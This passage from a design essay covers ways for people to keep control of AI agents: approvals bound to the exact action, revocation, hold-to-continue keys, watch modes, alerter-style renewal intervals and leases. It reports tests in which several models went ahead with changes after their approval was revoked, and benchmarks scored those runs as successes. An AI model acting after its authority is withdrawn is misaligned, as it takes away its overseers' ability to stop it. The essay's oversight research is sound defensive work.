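- **Eligibility:** the route by which the request arrived is still open. For example, nobody has canceled the job that the agent was working on.

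Every action needs a grant and a binding. The service's owner decides which of the other parts apply.

All five parts have to belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro shows why with the example of a support ticket whose version number goes up with each change. The owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version. The owner later revokes approval 4 but not approval 3.

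| | Is the approval still in force? | Is the version it was given for still current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

A carelessly written service might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current version. Approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, so the service changes the ticket, although the owner has no approval in force for changing version 8.

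The careless check requires only that each condition be met by some approval (∀ condition ∃ approval), while the sound check requires a single approval that meets every condition (∃ approval ∀ condition). To enforce this, Santos-Grueiro has each service label its statements with the approval they belong to, and the check rejects any mixture. If approval 4 were in force, the change could still go ahead even though approval 3 was out of date. The careless check's error appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories, so it is a mistake for designers to avoid rather than a known cause of harm.

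An agent's own work can also make an approval out of date. In a test with LangChain, a framework for building agents, each of five models asked for two changes to the same ticket at once, and both were approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain made the second change anyway in all five runs, but a service that checked at the commit point refused it.

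Such strictness can also block harmless work. Checks that relied on counters for a whole service blocked nine harmless actions because something unrelated had changed. All nine went through when the checks used only facts relevant to each action.

### When approvals and data are kept by different services

The final check and the action have to happen as one indivisible step, or someone could withdraw the approval between them. A service that holds both the approval and the ticket can lock them while it makes the change. If another service holds the approval, the ticket service can't lock it.

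In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a lease that covers one exact change to one version of the ticket. The reservation has an expiry time, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the change. Like other leases, an unused reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval first. In one scripted test, a reservation ran from tick 10 to tick 12 of a simulated clock, and the owner withdrew the approval at tick 11. The ticket service would still accept the reservation through tick 12 but refused it at tick 13.

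A short expiry limits this problem but can stop legitimate work. When sixteen workers shared one client program, the median time between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost no changes finished when reservations expired after 100 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process reduced the median delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of changes to separate targets then finished in time. Designers should measure the normal delay before they choose an expiry.

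The whole sequence, from the first check to the change, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy, Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check and less than a millisecond on average to the whole sequence. A person needs many seconds to read an approval card, so the delay is no reason to leave out the check.

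### Why telling the agent is not enough

A simpler design would tell the agent when an approval is withdrawn and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task by making a change that was no longer authorized, when the service itself did not check authorization.

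| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests.

The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only when an agent used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Notices also have to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model requested the change together with the preparatory step, before a notice could reach it. Even a careful agent can't respond to a withdrawal that comes after its last check, so the service has to make the final check.

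Ordinary measures of success can miss unauthorized changes. On three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval just before the first change. Every model except Qwen made the unauthorized change in all three of its runs, and the benchmark gave full credit each time.

An agent can sometimes continue its task after an action is refused. In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet prepared bug fixes for release, and the owner revoked their permission to publish to production without telling them. A service that didn't check the permission published all 12 fixes to production, while one that did check published none there. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent published to a separately approved test site instead, as its instructions allowed. The study is small and uses synthetic permissions, but the final check is needed regardless of these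 counts, because permission can be revoked after approval and before execution.

Many designers seem to hold a similar view. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 enforce permissions through fixed rules or by asking the user, although none comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct.

### Ending a permission when its subtask ends

Sometimes the person approves access for part of a task instead of a single action. An agent adding a timeout setting to a program may need to edit a second file for a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a harness called Portico that opens access to the second file when the agent asks, if the task's written rules allow it, and withdraws access when the tests pass. The agent can't extend the access by claiming that it is still working, because only events that the harness can observe, such as a test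 the harness ran itself, have any effect.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. In ten runs, the agent completed the task with both versions. When it later tried to read the file again, Portico blocked all ten attempts and the comparison version allowed them. In six scripted cases, the agent tried to write with an expired permission. Portico blocked every attempt, and the comparison version allowed them all. These results mainly confirm that the mechanism works as designed.

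Withdrawing access also kept the agent from finishing some tasks. In a set of 42 runs on real software projects, the agent completed all 42 tasks when permissions lasted to the end, but only 31 under Portico. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for new ones. A designer can reduce this loss by providing a way to reopen access, but this leads to more requests.

Withdrawing permission may also come too late to stop calls already in progress. Unless the harness checks the permission again immediately before each effect, the withdrawal blocks only later requests.

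### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden workflow

A user can approve exactly the action that is executed without knowing that it breaks an earlier instruction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and allowed the agent to send email, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, and the final request doesn't show this.

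The researchers designed an approval screen that repeats the user's original restriction word for word, shows the exact action, and summarizes the combined result of the earlier steps, for example "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the recorded events behind that summary, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence. The screen leaves the user to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

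They tested it on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
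| Also the restriction and a full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organizing them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, and they might do worse at work, where such requests are rarer.

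The summary can't be more accurate than the record behind it. The system tracks where each file came from, and a new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. When the researchers let the system block actions by itself, the number of malicious runs that ended in a forbidden effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced harmless task completion to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of someone's attention than reviewing cases the software can settle.

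### Judgment before the step, and events after it

An approval works best before an irreversible step because it removes the time pressure. The payment waits while the bookkeeper reads the card, finds the invoice and, if she likes, calls the printer. If she takes an hour to decide, the only effect is to delay the payment.

An approval bound to exactly what will be executed can prevent some errors that a user holding a key would catch too late. In the earlier example of the 2,000 invitations, if the user had approved the list together with a fingerprint of the right file, the harness would have refused to send the first message with the wrong attachment, whether or not she was watching.

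But the check can't catch a problem that nobody anticipated when designing it. Suppose the attachment is right, but after 300 messages have gone out, the first recipients reply that the invitation's date is a public holiday. The remaining 1,700 messages match what the user approved, and every fact on the harness's list still holds, so the harness sends them all unless someone stops it.

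## Building a control that must be held

If the sender of those invitations had to hold down a key while they went out, she could read the first replies and let go, stopping the remaining 1,700. Machine builders have specified such controls for decades. Their standards cover questions that also arise for agents, such as what the control should do, when a worker must use one, and what must happen before a stopped machine may move again.

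### Permitting motion without commanding it

Two kinds of machine control stop the machine when someone lets go. With a hold-to-run control, pressing the button also starts the motion, as on a hoist whose hook rises only while the operator presses "up". An enabling device doesn't start anything. ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, describes it as an extra device, used with a start control, that lets the machine run while someone keeps pressing it. *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, by Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues, also distinguishes between the enabling device, which the worker uses to permit motion, and the control that commands it.

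Enabling devices are most common on teach pendants, the handheld panels that workers use to program industrial robots. The worker often stands within reach of the robot's arm, which can move only while she holds the enabling switch. ISO 10218-1, the robot standard that Fukui and colleagues quote, requires this switch to work independently of every other motion control.

A held key for an agent should work like an enabling device. The user's request starts the task and the key only permits it to run, so accidentally leaning on the keyboard doesn't start anything. The key should also have no other function. If it is the Enter key and a confirmation box opens while the user is holding it, the computer may treat the keypress as approval of a payment she hasn't read.

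UN Regulation 79, the international rules for vehicle steering, takes a similar approach to remote-controlled parking. The driver starts the maneuver from near the car, which then steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. The remote control can't directly influence any of these, but the driver has to keep actuating it throughout. The car must stop immediately if she lets go, if the signal fails, or if she goes beyond the maker's stated range, which may not exceed 6 meters. At that distance, a driver can see much of what the car might hit. Tesla's Summon pauses at 100 meters instead. For an agent, a harness could replace the distance limit with a rule that the agent can act only in a window that the user has open.

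### When the rules require a hold

ISO 12100 requires a held control for some work on machines, but not for normal production. According to the extracts in *Operation of enabling switches*, the requirement applies to "setting, teaching, process changeover, fault-finding, cleaning or maintenance" when workers have to remove a guard or disable a protective device and still run the machine. The dangerous parts may then operate only while someone holds the control.

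The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires sustained action in the same situation and for moving a self-propelled machine whose driver walks alongside. A platform that lifts people needs a hold-to-run control unless it is completely enclosed. The walls of an enclosed cabin keep passengers from falling or getting crushed, so pressing a button once may be enough.

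In normal production, the robot works behind a fence and nobody has to hold a control. When someone is inside the fence, the held control protects them instead, usually together with a lower speed or a smaller range of motion. An agent can work the same way. It could write the 2,000 invitations in a test copy of the mailbox that can't send anything, and nobody would need to hold a key during that step. The user would hold the key only while the agent sends the invitations from her real account, which takes about 17 minutes at two a second.

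### Letting go and clenching

A worker who sees a robot arm swing toward her may not let go of the switch. The American robot standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, notes that tests have shown people in an emergency may "release an object, or hold on tighter". If she clenched an ordinary switch in fright, the robot would keep moving.

When nobody is touching the three-position switch, it is off and the robot can't move. A light press moves it to the middle position, which permits motion. A hard squeeze pushes it past the middle and turns it off again, stopping the robot. The robot maker Epson labels that last position "panic" in its *Enable Switch*.

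An international standard for these switches, IEC 60947-5-8, limits the force needed to hold the switch in the middle to 10 newtons, about the weight of a liter of water, and requires at least twice the holding force to push past the middle. Nobuhiro, Miyauchi and colleagues (2002) point out in *The International-Standard Complied 3-Position Enabling Switch Developed Based on Ergonomics* that programming a robot can take a whole day, so the switch needs to be easy to hold. Workers' grip also drifts as they concentrate on the task, so without a clear difference in force they would keep stopping the robot by accident.

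The evidence about what startled people do is weaker than the switch's place in the standards suggests. The American note doesn't identify its tests. Nobuhiro, Fukui and their colleagues worked for IDEC, which sells the switches and pushed for the international standard.

*Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2015) provides some independent evidence for clenching. People guided a robotic exoskeleton by a handle to keep a laser dot on a path. When the exoskeleton suddenly pulled the dot away, their grip tightened about 0.2 seconds before they pushed back. When they chose to change paths, they pushed first and their grip changed about 0.3 seconds later. The early tightening therefore looks like a reflex. But their task was to keep the dot on the path, so they had good reason to hold on, and the experiment can't show how often a frightened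 person would let go.

In an experiment at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, twelve men held down a touch pad while they watched a robot (Collins, 1989, *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*). They were instructed to release the pad when the robot malfunctioned, then press an emergency stop button on the same pendant. Pressing the button after releasing the pad took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. So for someone alert and well practiced, a hold saves very little time over a stop button within easy reach. The men stood safely behind a barrier, so the experiment didn't test how people react when frightened.

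The three-position switch works whichever reaction is more common, but it fails if the person freezes with her grip unchanged. Nobuhiro and colleagues recommend also putting an emergency stop on the pendant. The emergency stop lets her stop the machine deliberately, since the three-position switch is designed for unthinking reactions.

A person startled by an agent is more likely to type or click than to squeeze anything. Summer Yue, for example, typed messages while an agent was trashing her inbox. A harness could treat any unexpected key, click or message during a hold like a hard squeeze and stop the agent. It would have to exempt scrolling, or users would stop the agent whenever they scrolled to check what it had done. Designers should test this with users, since the robot experiments are weak evidence of how people react to a screen.

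### OpenAI's watch mode

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that carried out tasks in a remote browser. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). OpenAI called this watch mode. Instead of holding a key, the user signaled assent by being active on the open page. This activity showed that she was there but not that she was following the work. After a pause, she saw a warning with two choices, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

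OpenAI kept watch mode when it folded Operator into ChatGPT agent that July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode started when the agent used the browser in a sensitive context, such as while logged in to an email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. That was a sensible precaution, because an agent that has read someone's mail could leak it on any site it visits afterward.

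OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists watch mode alongside confirmations, where the agent asked the user before actions such as sending an email or placing an order. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors, eight of them easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong food order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a larger test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI (2025) reported in an addendum that the next version of Operator reached 94%. ChatGPT agent scored 91% on the corresponding measure.

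The system cards have no comparable figures for watch mode, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many errors it prevented. It probably did little against single acts such as sending an email or placing an order, which take effect at once. One advantage over confirmations was that the pause did not depend on a request from the model. That would be most useful if malicious text on a web page led the agent through a series of wrong steps. OpenAI counted watch mode among its defenses against such attacks, known as prompt injection.

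Watch mode seems to have disappeared with the products that had it. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser also paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. But OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, according to its help page, *ChatGPT agent*.

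The replacement, a cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, keeps working after the user closes her computer. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, but OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists no requirement to watch. Since 25 August it has also worked on sites that need a login (Voorhees, 2026, *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*). An agent can therefore work in a signed-in account with nobody present, which watch mode was meant to prevent.

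Since May 2026, Codex has been able to operate apps on a Mac whose screen is off and locked, as MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported. The user has to turn this on. If Codex detects someone at the keyboard or pointer, it relocks the Mac and can't unlock it again until the user has unlocked it by hand. This protects the Mac from a passerby, but it is the opposite of a hold, because the agent continues while nobody is there and stops when someone touches the machine. OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises people to stay present for payment and security settings but doesn't describe anything that would enforce this.

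### From the key to a safe state

Someone building a hold-to-continue control for an agent first has to decide what the person holds, such as a key, a spot on a phone's screen or a foot pedal. Making sure the harness registers the release is harder. A keyboard sends a signal when the user presses a key and another when she releases it. If the connection fails in between, the second signal never arrives and the harness continues to treat the key as held.

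The robot standard ISO 10218-1 requires that a loss of power count as a stop and that dropping the switch not permit motion. For an agent, the user's device can send a "still held" message several times a second, and the harness can stop the agent when the messages cease. If messages normally arrive every 0.2 seconds and the harness stops the agent at the third missing one, a lost connection stops the agent within about 0.6 seconds, plus any time the current tool call needs.

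Enabling switches also contain two separate contacts, and a safety relay blocks the machine if one is open while the other is closed. A harness could similarly have two independent programs check the hold, so that a bug in one can't keep the agent running.

The designer also has to decide in advance, for each tool, what the harness does with a half-finished step when the user lets go. Sometimes reordering the work creates a safe state where there was none. For example, an agent moving mail between accounts can copy one message, check that the copy has arrived, and only then delete the original. If the user lets go partway through, the worst result is one duplicate.

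Other tasks need an active step to make stopping safe. UN Regulation 79 requires a car that stops in the middle of a parking maneuver to keep itself from rolling away. An agent that has taken a website offline to update it may have to restore the old version before it pauses. The harness therefore needs a list of cleanup actions that the agent may still perform after the person releases the control. That list should be as narrow as possible, since the agent performs these actions without the person's continuing assent.

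Restarting should require a new action. Under IEC 60204-1, a three-position switch must not permit motion again when it returns from the hard squeeze to the middle position. As Fukui and colleagues explain, a worker who squeezes the switch in fright will soon relax her hand, and that must not restart the robot. To restart it, she has to release the switch completely and press it again.

For an agent, the same problem arises when a connection drops and comes back while the user is still holding the key. She may not know that the agent stopped, and the mailbox may have changed in the meantime. Before the agent continues, the harness should show her what the agent finished, discard any tool calls left from before the stop, and wait for her to release the key and press it again. The harness must also recheck any approvals the work depends on.

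### What a hold costs

A hold takes up one person for as long as the agent works, so running six agents at once takes six people. With approval, one person can approve six plans and then leave. Operator let users run several tasks at once, but on sensitive sites watch mode largely canceled that benefit, since moving to another conversation paused the task. An agent can work overnight only if someone stays up to hold the control. Holds shared among several people are even more demanding. ISO 10218-1 lets a robot move only while everyone with an enabling device inside the guarded area is holding the device in its middle position, so the robot stops if any one of them slips.

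The harness also can't distinguish a lost connection from a refusal. Treating both as a refusal is safe but makes long jobs impractical. Suppose a user's phone loses its connection at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The 17-minute run of invitations then has about a 43% chance of at least one interruption, and an eight-hour job would stop about 16 times. If the user only has to press again after each stop, the short run is still practical, but a hold is poorly suited to a task that can't quickly reach a safe state.

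Some people also can't hold a control, for instance because they have a tremor, arthritis or paralysis, or because they work by voice. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for accessible websites, require keyboard functions to work without specific timings for individual keystrokes, so a web page that offers a held key as the only way to use an agent may not meet this requirement. A switch that stays on until pressed again would be easier to use, but the agent would keep running if the user fainted or left. Many of these users could instead answer a check every few minutes, by voice if necessary, and the agent would still stop if no answer came.

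## Setting how often assent must be renewed

An agent can ask the user to renew consent every few minutes, which falls between requiring a constant hold and asking for a single approval. How soon the agent stops after the user leaves depends mainly on the renewal interval. Railways have had to choose such an interval for train drivers, and computer scientists have faced a similar choice for machines that share files.

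### A fixed distance on the railway

The US rule on alerters, 49 CFR 229.140, covers locomotives outside passenger service that lead trains at more than 25 miles per hour. In the text that FindLaw (2025) reproduces, the interval comes from a formula:

interval in seconds = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

The actual setting has to be within 10 seconds of the result. At 60 mph, the formula gives 40 seconds. A train at that speed covers a mile a minute, so it travels two-thirds of a mile in one interval. At 30 mph the interval is 80 seconds, and the train again travels two-thirds of a mile, because the speed cancels out:

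distance = speed × (2400 ÷ speed) ÷ 3600 = ⅔ mile

The 3600 converts seconds to hours. The formula fixes how far a train can go without a response from its driver, so the time allowed varies with the train's speed.

| Speed | Interval | Distance in one interval | Range with the 10-second tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 120 s | 0.33 miles | 0.31 to 0.36 miles |
| 20 mph | 120 s | 0.67 miles | 0.61 to 0.72 miles |
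| 40 mph | 60 s | 0.67 miles | 0.56 to 0.78 miles |
| 60 mph | 40 s | 0.67 miles | 0.50 to 0.83 miles |
| 80 mph | 30 s | 0.67 miles | 0.44 to 0.89 miles |

The first row is an exception. As originally published in April 2012, the rule applied the formula at every speed, which would have given a train at 10 mph four minutes between checks. The Association of American Railroads, whose own standard had a maximum of about 120 seconds, objected. The Federal Railroad Administration's reply that December, *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), accepted 120 seconds, give or take 10, for speeds below 20 mph. The association also asked to be allowed shorter intervals at all speeds, but the agency kept the formula for 20 mph and above, so an interval that is too short also breaks the rule at those speeds.

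A driver who is busy with the controls may never have to answer a check. At least three of six listed operations must restart the timer, and these include moving the throttle or brake handles, sounding the horn and ringing the bell. The original April rule, also called *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), explains that having several kinds of reset makes it harder for the driver to repeat one by reflex. A harness could similarly restart its timer when the user corrects the agent's plan or opens a file the agent has changed, so that it interrupts her only when she has done nothing for a while. Moving the mouse would be much weaker evidence that she is following the work.

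Two rail unions wanted alerters on slower locomotives too. The agency declined because the risk of injury and damage is lower at low speed. Some of an agent's work may likewise need no renewals, for example when the agent only reads files or works in a test copy.

When the interval runs out, an alarm sounds, and if the driver doesn't respond, the alerter applies the brakes. On locomotives that entered service after June 2013, a visual warning must appear at least five seconds before the alarm. The rule doesn't set how long the alarm sounds before the brakes apply. At 60 mph, each second the alarm sounds adds 88 feet to the two-thirds of a mile, and the train then needs more distance to stop.

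### Time and distance together

German trains have a vigilance device called the Sifa (*Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, "safety driving circuit"). In a common version, the driver holds down a pedal or button and releases it briefly every 30 seconds. If she doesn't, a light comes on, then a sound plays for a few seconds, and then the train stops automatically. A prewar version had to stay pressed but needed no periodic release. It gave no reliable protection if the driver became incapacitated, as Jordan Gandolfo (2025) explains in *Sicherheitsgerichtete Entwicklung und Sicherheitsnachweis eines bahntechnischen SIL3-Systems am Beispiel einer Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*. The newer version combines a hold with a renewal, since the driver has to show at intervals that she can still move.

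East Germany's railway went further with the Sifa 86, which gives a light signal at random intervals of 40 to 50 seconds. It also requires a response after 400 meters, or after 800 meters on vehicles built for 100 kilometers per hour or more, however recently the driver last responded. A train at 72 kilometers per hour covers 800 meters in 40 seconds, so above that speed the distance limit always comes first on these faster vehicles. The US formula's two-thirds of a mile is about 1,070 meters, so the Sifa 86 is somewhat stricter.

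The German standard for these devices (VDE, 2016) covers three types: one based on time and distance, one based on time alone, and one that prompts the driver. The European Union's specification for locomotives and passenger trains (2025) requires a device that monitors the driver's activity, and it gives operating rules on driver vigilance to go with that requirement.

### What short and long leases cost

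Computers use leases too. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed them for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. The copies saved the workstations from repeatedly fetching the same file, but a copy became outdated if someone changed the original.

When the server gave a workstation a lease of, say, ten seconds, it let nobody change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. The workstation could use its copy without checking with the server again until the lease ran out. When someone wanted to change the file, the server asked every leaseholder for approval or waited for the leases to run out.

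A workstation with a short lease has to renew it often. A longer lease means fewer requests, but if the workstation crashes, everyone who wants to change the file has to wait until the lease ends. The server may also have to get approval for a change from a workstation that finished with the file some time ago.

Gray and Cheriton worked out how many requests a lease saves. Suppose a workstation reads a file R times a second and each lease gives it t seconds of use. One request then covers the read that prompted it and, on average, R × t further reads. Compared with asking before every read, the share of requests that remains is

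1 ÷ (1 + R × t).

On their system, R was 0.864, so a one-second lease leaves 54% of the requests, a ten-second lease about 10%, and a thirty-second lease about 4%. Most of the saving comes in the first few seconds. When they also counted the server's other work, a ten-second lease produced only 4.5% more traffic than one that never expired, and they recommended a term of about ten seconds.

The ten-second lease doesn't carry over to people, because a server can answer requests in milliseconds and doesn't get tired of them. But in both cases, the longer a lease already is, the fewer renewals are removed by extending it. Extending an agent's lease from one minute to ten cuts renewals from 60 an hour to 6. Going from ten minutes to twenty removes only three more an hour, while doubling the time the agent may work after its user leaves.

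Another difference is that in the file system, the workstation renewed its own lease. Gray and Cheriton considered letting it renew early to avoid delays, but pointed out that an idle workstation would then keep renewing. Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of a lease used for consent, because if an app on the user's phone renewed it, the agent could keep working after she had fallen asleep.

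### Lost contact and bad clocks

A permission with no end date lasts until a message withdrawing it arrives. Gray and Cheriton discuss a system of this kind, the later version of the Andrew file system, in which the server notified workstations when a file changed. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead, and that workstation might continue with the old data. A check every ten minutes limited how long a workstation could do this.

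A lease needs no such message. If a user's phone loses its connection in a tunnel, she can't tell the agent to stop, but she knows when its permission will run out, and the harness can detect the same deadline from its own clock.

Leases granted before a server crashes are still valid after it restarts. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy was for the server to remember the longest term it had granted and, after restarting, wait that long before allowing changes. If the service that issues an agent's leases crashes, it should likewise wait one full term before treating the agent as stopped, for instance before giving the same job to another agent.

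Leases also depend on clocks, and only some clock errors are dangerous. If the leaseholder's clock runs slow, it continues after its permission has ended. If the server's clock runs fast, the server assumes too early that the lease is over. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. Gray and Cheriton therefore shortened the term at the leaseholder's end:

usable term = granted term − delivery time − allowance for clock differences

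If a 60-second lease takes two seconds to arrive and the allowance is one second, the agent can use 57 seconds of it. A three-second lease would leave the agent no usable time.

If the server grants a duration instead of a deadline, the clocks don't have to show the same time of day, as long as they run at nearly the same rate. But some timers stop while a laptop sleeps, so a lease with two minutes left when the user closes the lid may still have two minutes left the next morning. An agent that can run commands might also be able to set the clock back. The harness should use a timer that keeps counting during sleep and that the agent can't change.

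### How much an agent can do unattended

If a user leaves just after renewing, the agent can continue for the whole interval plus the interrupt latency. A warning before the stop adds to this, so the longest time the agent can work unattended is

exposure = renewal interval + warning time + stopping time.

Multiplying this by the agent's pace gives the number of unattended actions. Only consequential actions count, such as sending a message or changing a record, but not reading a page.

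Suppose an agent takes three consequential actions a minute, the interval is 600 seconds, the warning lasts 30 seconds and stopping takes 10. The exposure is at most 640 seconds, enough for 32 actions. If the user is equally likely to leave at any point in the interval, the average is 17 actions.

Now suppose she is willing to correct at most five mistaken actions. At this pace, five actions take 100 seconds. Warning and stopping take 40 seconds, so the interval can be at most 60 seconds, and she has to renew 60 times an hour. Few people would put up with that for long, and frequent prompts may make their answers less careful.

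Unlike a train, many agents can safely pause every time a warning starts. If the harness withholds consequential actions from that moment, the 30 seconds no longer count toward the exposure. The interval can then be 90 seconds, or 40 renewals an hour.

Another way is to count actions instead of seconds. Each renewal covers five actions, and the harness blocks the sixth. At three actions a minute, this takes 36 renewals an hour. Counting actions helps most when the agent speeds up. The table compares the four designs at the original pace and at four times that pace, assuming the user renews as soon as the interval or count runs out.

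| Design | At 3 actions a minute | At 12 actions a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 600-second interval | 32 unattended actions, 6 renewals an hour | 128 actions, 6 renewals |
| 60-second interval | 5 actions, 60 renewals | 20 actions, 60 renewals |
| 90-second interval, no actions during the warning | 5 actions, 40 renewals | 20 actions, 40 renewals |
| Five actions per renewal | 5 actions, 36 renewals | 5 actions, 144 renewals |

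A lease counted in actions works like the alerter formula, with actions in place of distance. A harness could also shorten a timed interval as the agent speeds up, but only up to a point. If warning and stopping take 40 seconds, an agent working at 7.5 actions a minute takes five actions in that time alone, so above that pace no timed interval can keep the total to five.

Counting actions doesn't make a fast agent easy to supervise, since the user would have to renew assent 144 times an hour, but the frequent stops make the problem visible. With a timer, the number of unattended actions would quadruple without the user noticing. At 144 renewals an hour, it is probably better to slow the agent down, have it prepare its work for a single approval, or make its actions reversible so that the limit can be higher.

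The limit is useful only if the count is strict. The harness should count each action when it passes on the tool call, not when the action finishes, because an agent that makes ten calls at once could otherwise exceed the limit before the first one finishes. A renewal should reset the number of remaining actions to five rather than add five to it. Otherwise, a user who clicks ten times in a row will have permitted fifty actions. A warning after the third action gives the user time to renew before the agent has to stop.

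Counting tool calls can also mislead, because one call can delete a single message or a thousand. A better unit is one that measures the possible harm, such as messages deleted, people contacted or dollars spent. If an agent may spend up to $500 per renewal and is about to make a $2,000 payment, the harness should require the user to approve that payment instead of letting them renew four times.

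A slow agent has the opposite problem. If it acts once every 20 minutes, a lease of five actions lasts an hour and forty minutes, and the user may have left long before the last one. The remedy, as in the Sifa 86, is to set two limits and apply whichever is reached first. An agent's lease could end after five actions or ten minutes.

### Reconsidering permission when conditions change

A lease limits how old a person's assent can be, but the facts behind that assent may change a minute after she gives it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes ACCA, a system that reconsiders what an agent may do whenever something relevant to its permission changes. Earlier research on *usage control* proposed that a system should keep checking a permission while someone uses it.

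ACCA ties an agent's permissions to the evidence that it can be trusted with them. Suppose a firm has tested a trading agent in calm markets and, because of the results, lets it place orders by itself. Then the market crashes. The test results no longer apply, because nobody tested the agent in such conditions. Although the agent hasn't changed, the firm's policy might now require it to trade in smaller amounts, get a person's approval or only make recommendations. If new tests cover the new conditions, the agent can regain some freedom, up to a ceiling the firm has set.

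Many kinds of change can trigger such a review. The agent may get a new model, prompt, tool, memory or skill. A service it depends on may deteriorate, or a security control may fail. Its behavior may be worrying, or the people responsible may decide to accept less risk. ACCA records which evidence depends on which conditions, so only the permissions that a change could affect need review.

Each time the agent's permissions change, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one. Shajari gives the example of an order that the system authorizes under epoch 41 and places in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the counter moves to 42. The program that checks the last step refuses the order because it has the old number, and the order then needs a new authorization. If a review leaves the permissions unchanged, the counter does not change and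 the order can proceed.

Shajari built a trading prototype and ran it through scripted scenarios. It refused actions that no rule allowed, reduced the agent's permissions when evidence stopped applying, and restored them later. It also left permissions alone when a change didn't matter and rejected outdated orders at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker.

These tests show that the program follows its own rules in one field, but not that ACCA would work in another field or prevent an agent from doing harm. Shajari also didn't test whether the gateway can stop an order if the permissions change at the moment it goes out. Stopping the order then requires an indivisible final check of the kind Santos-Grueiro built.

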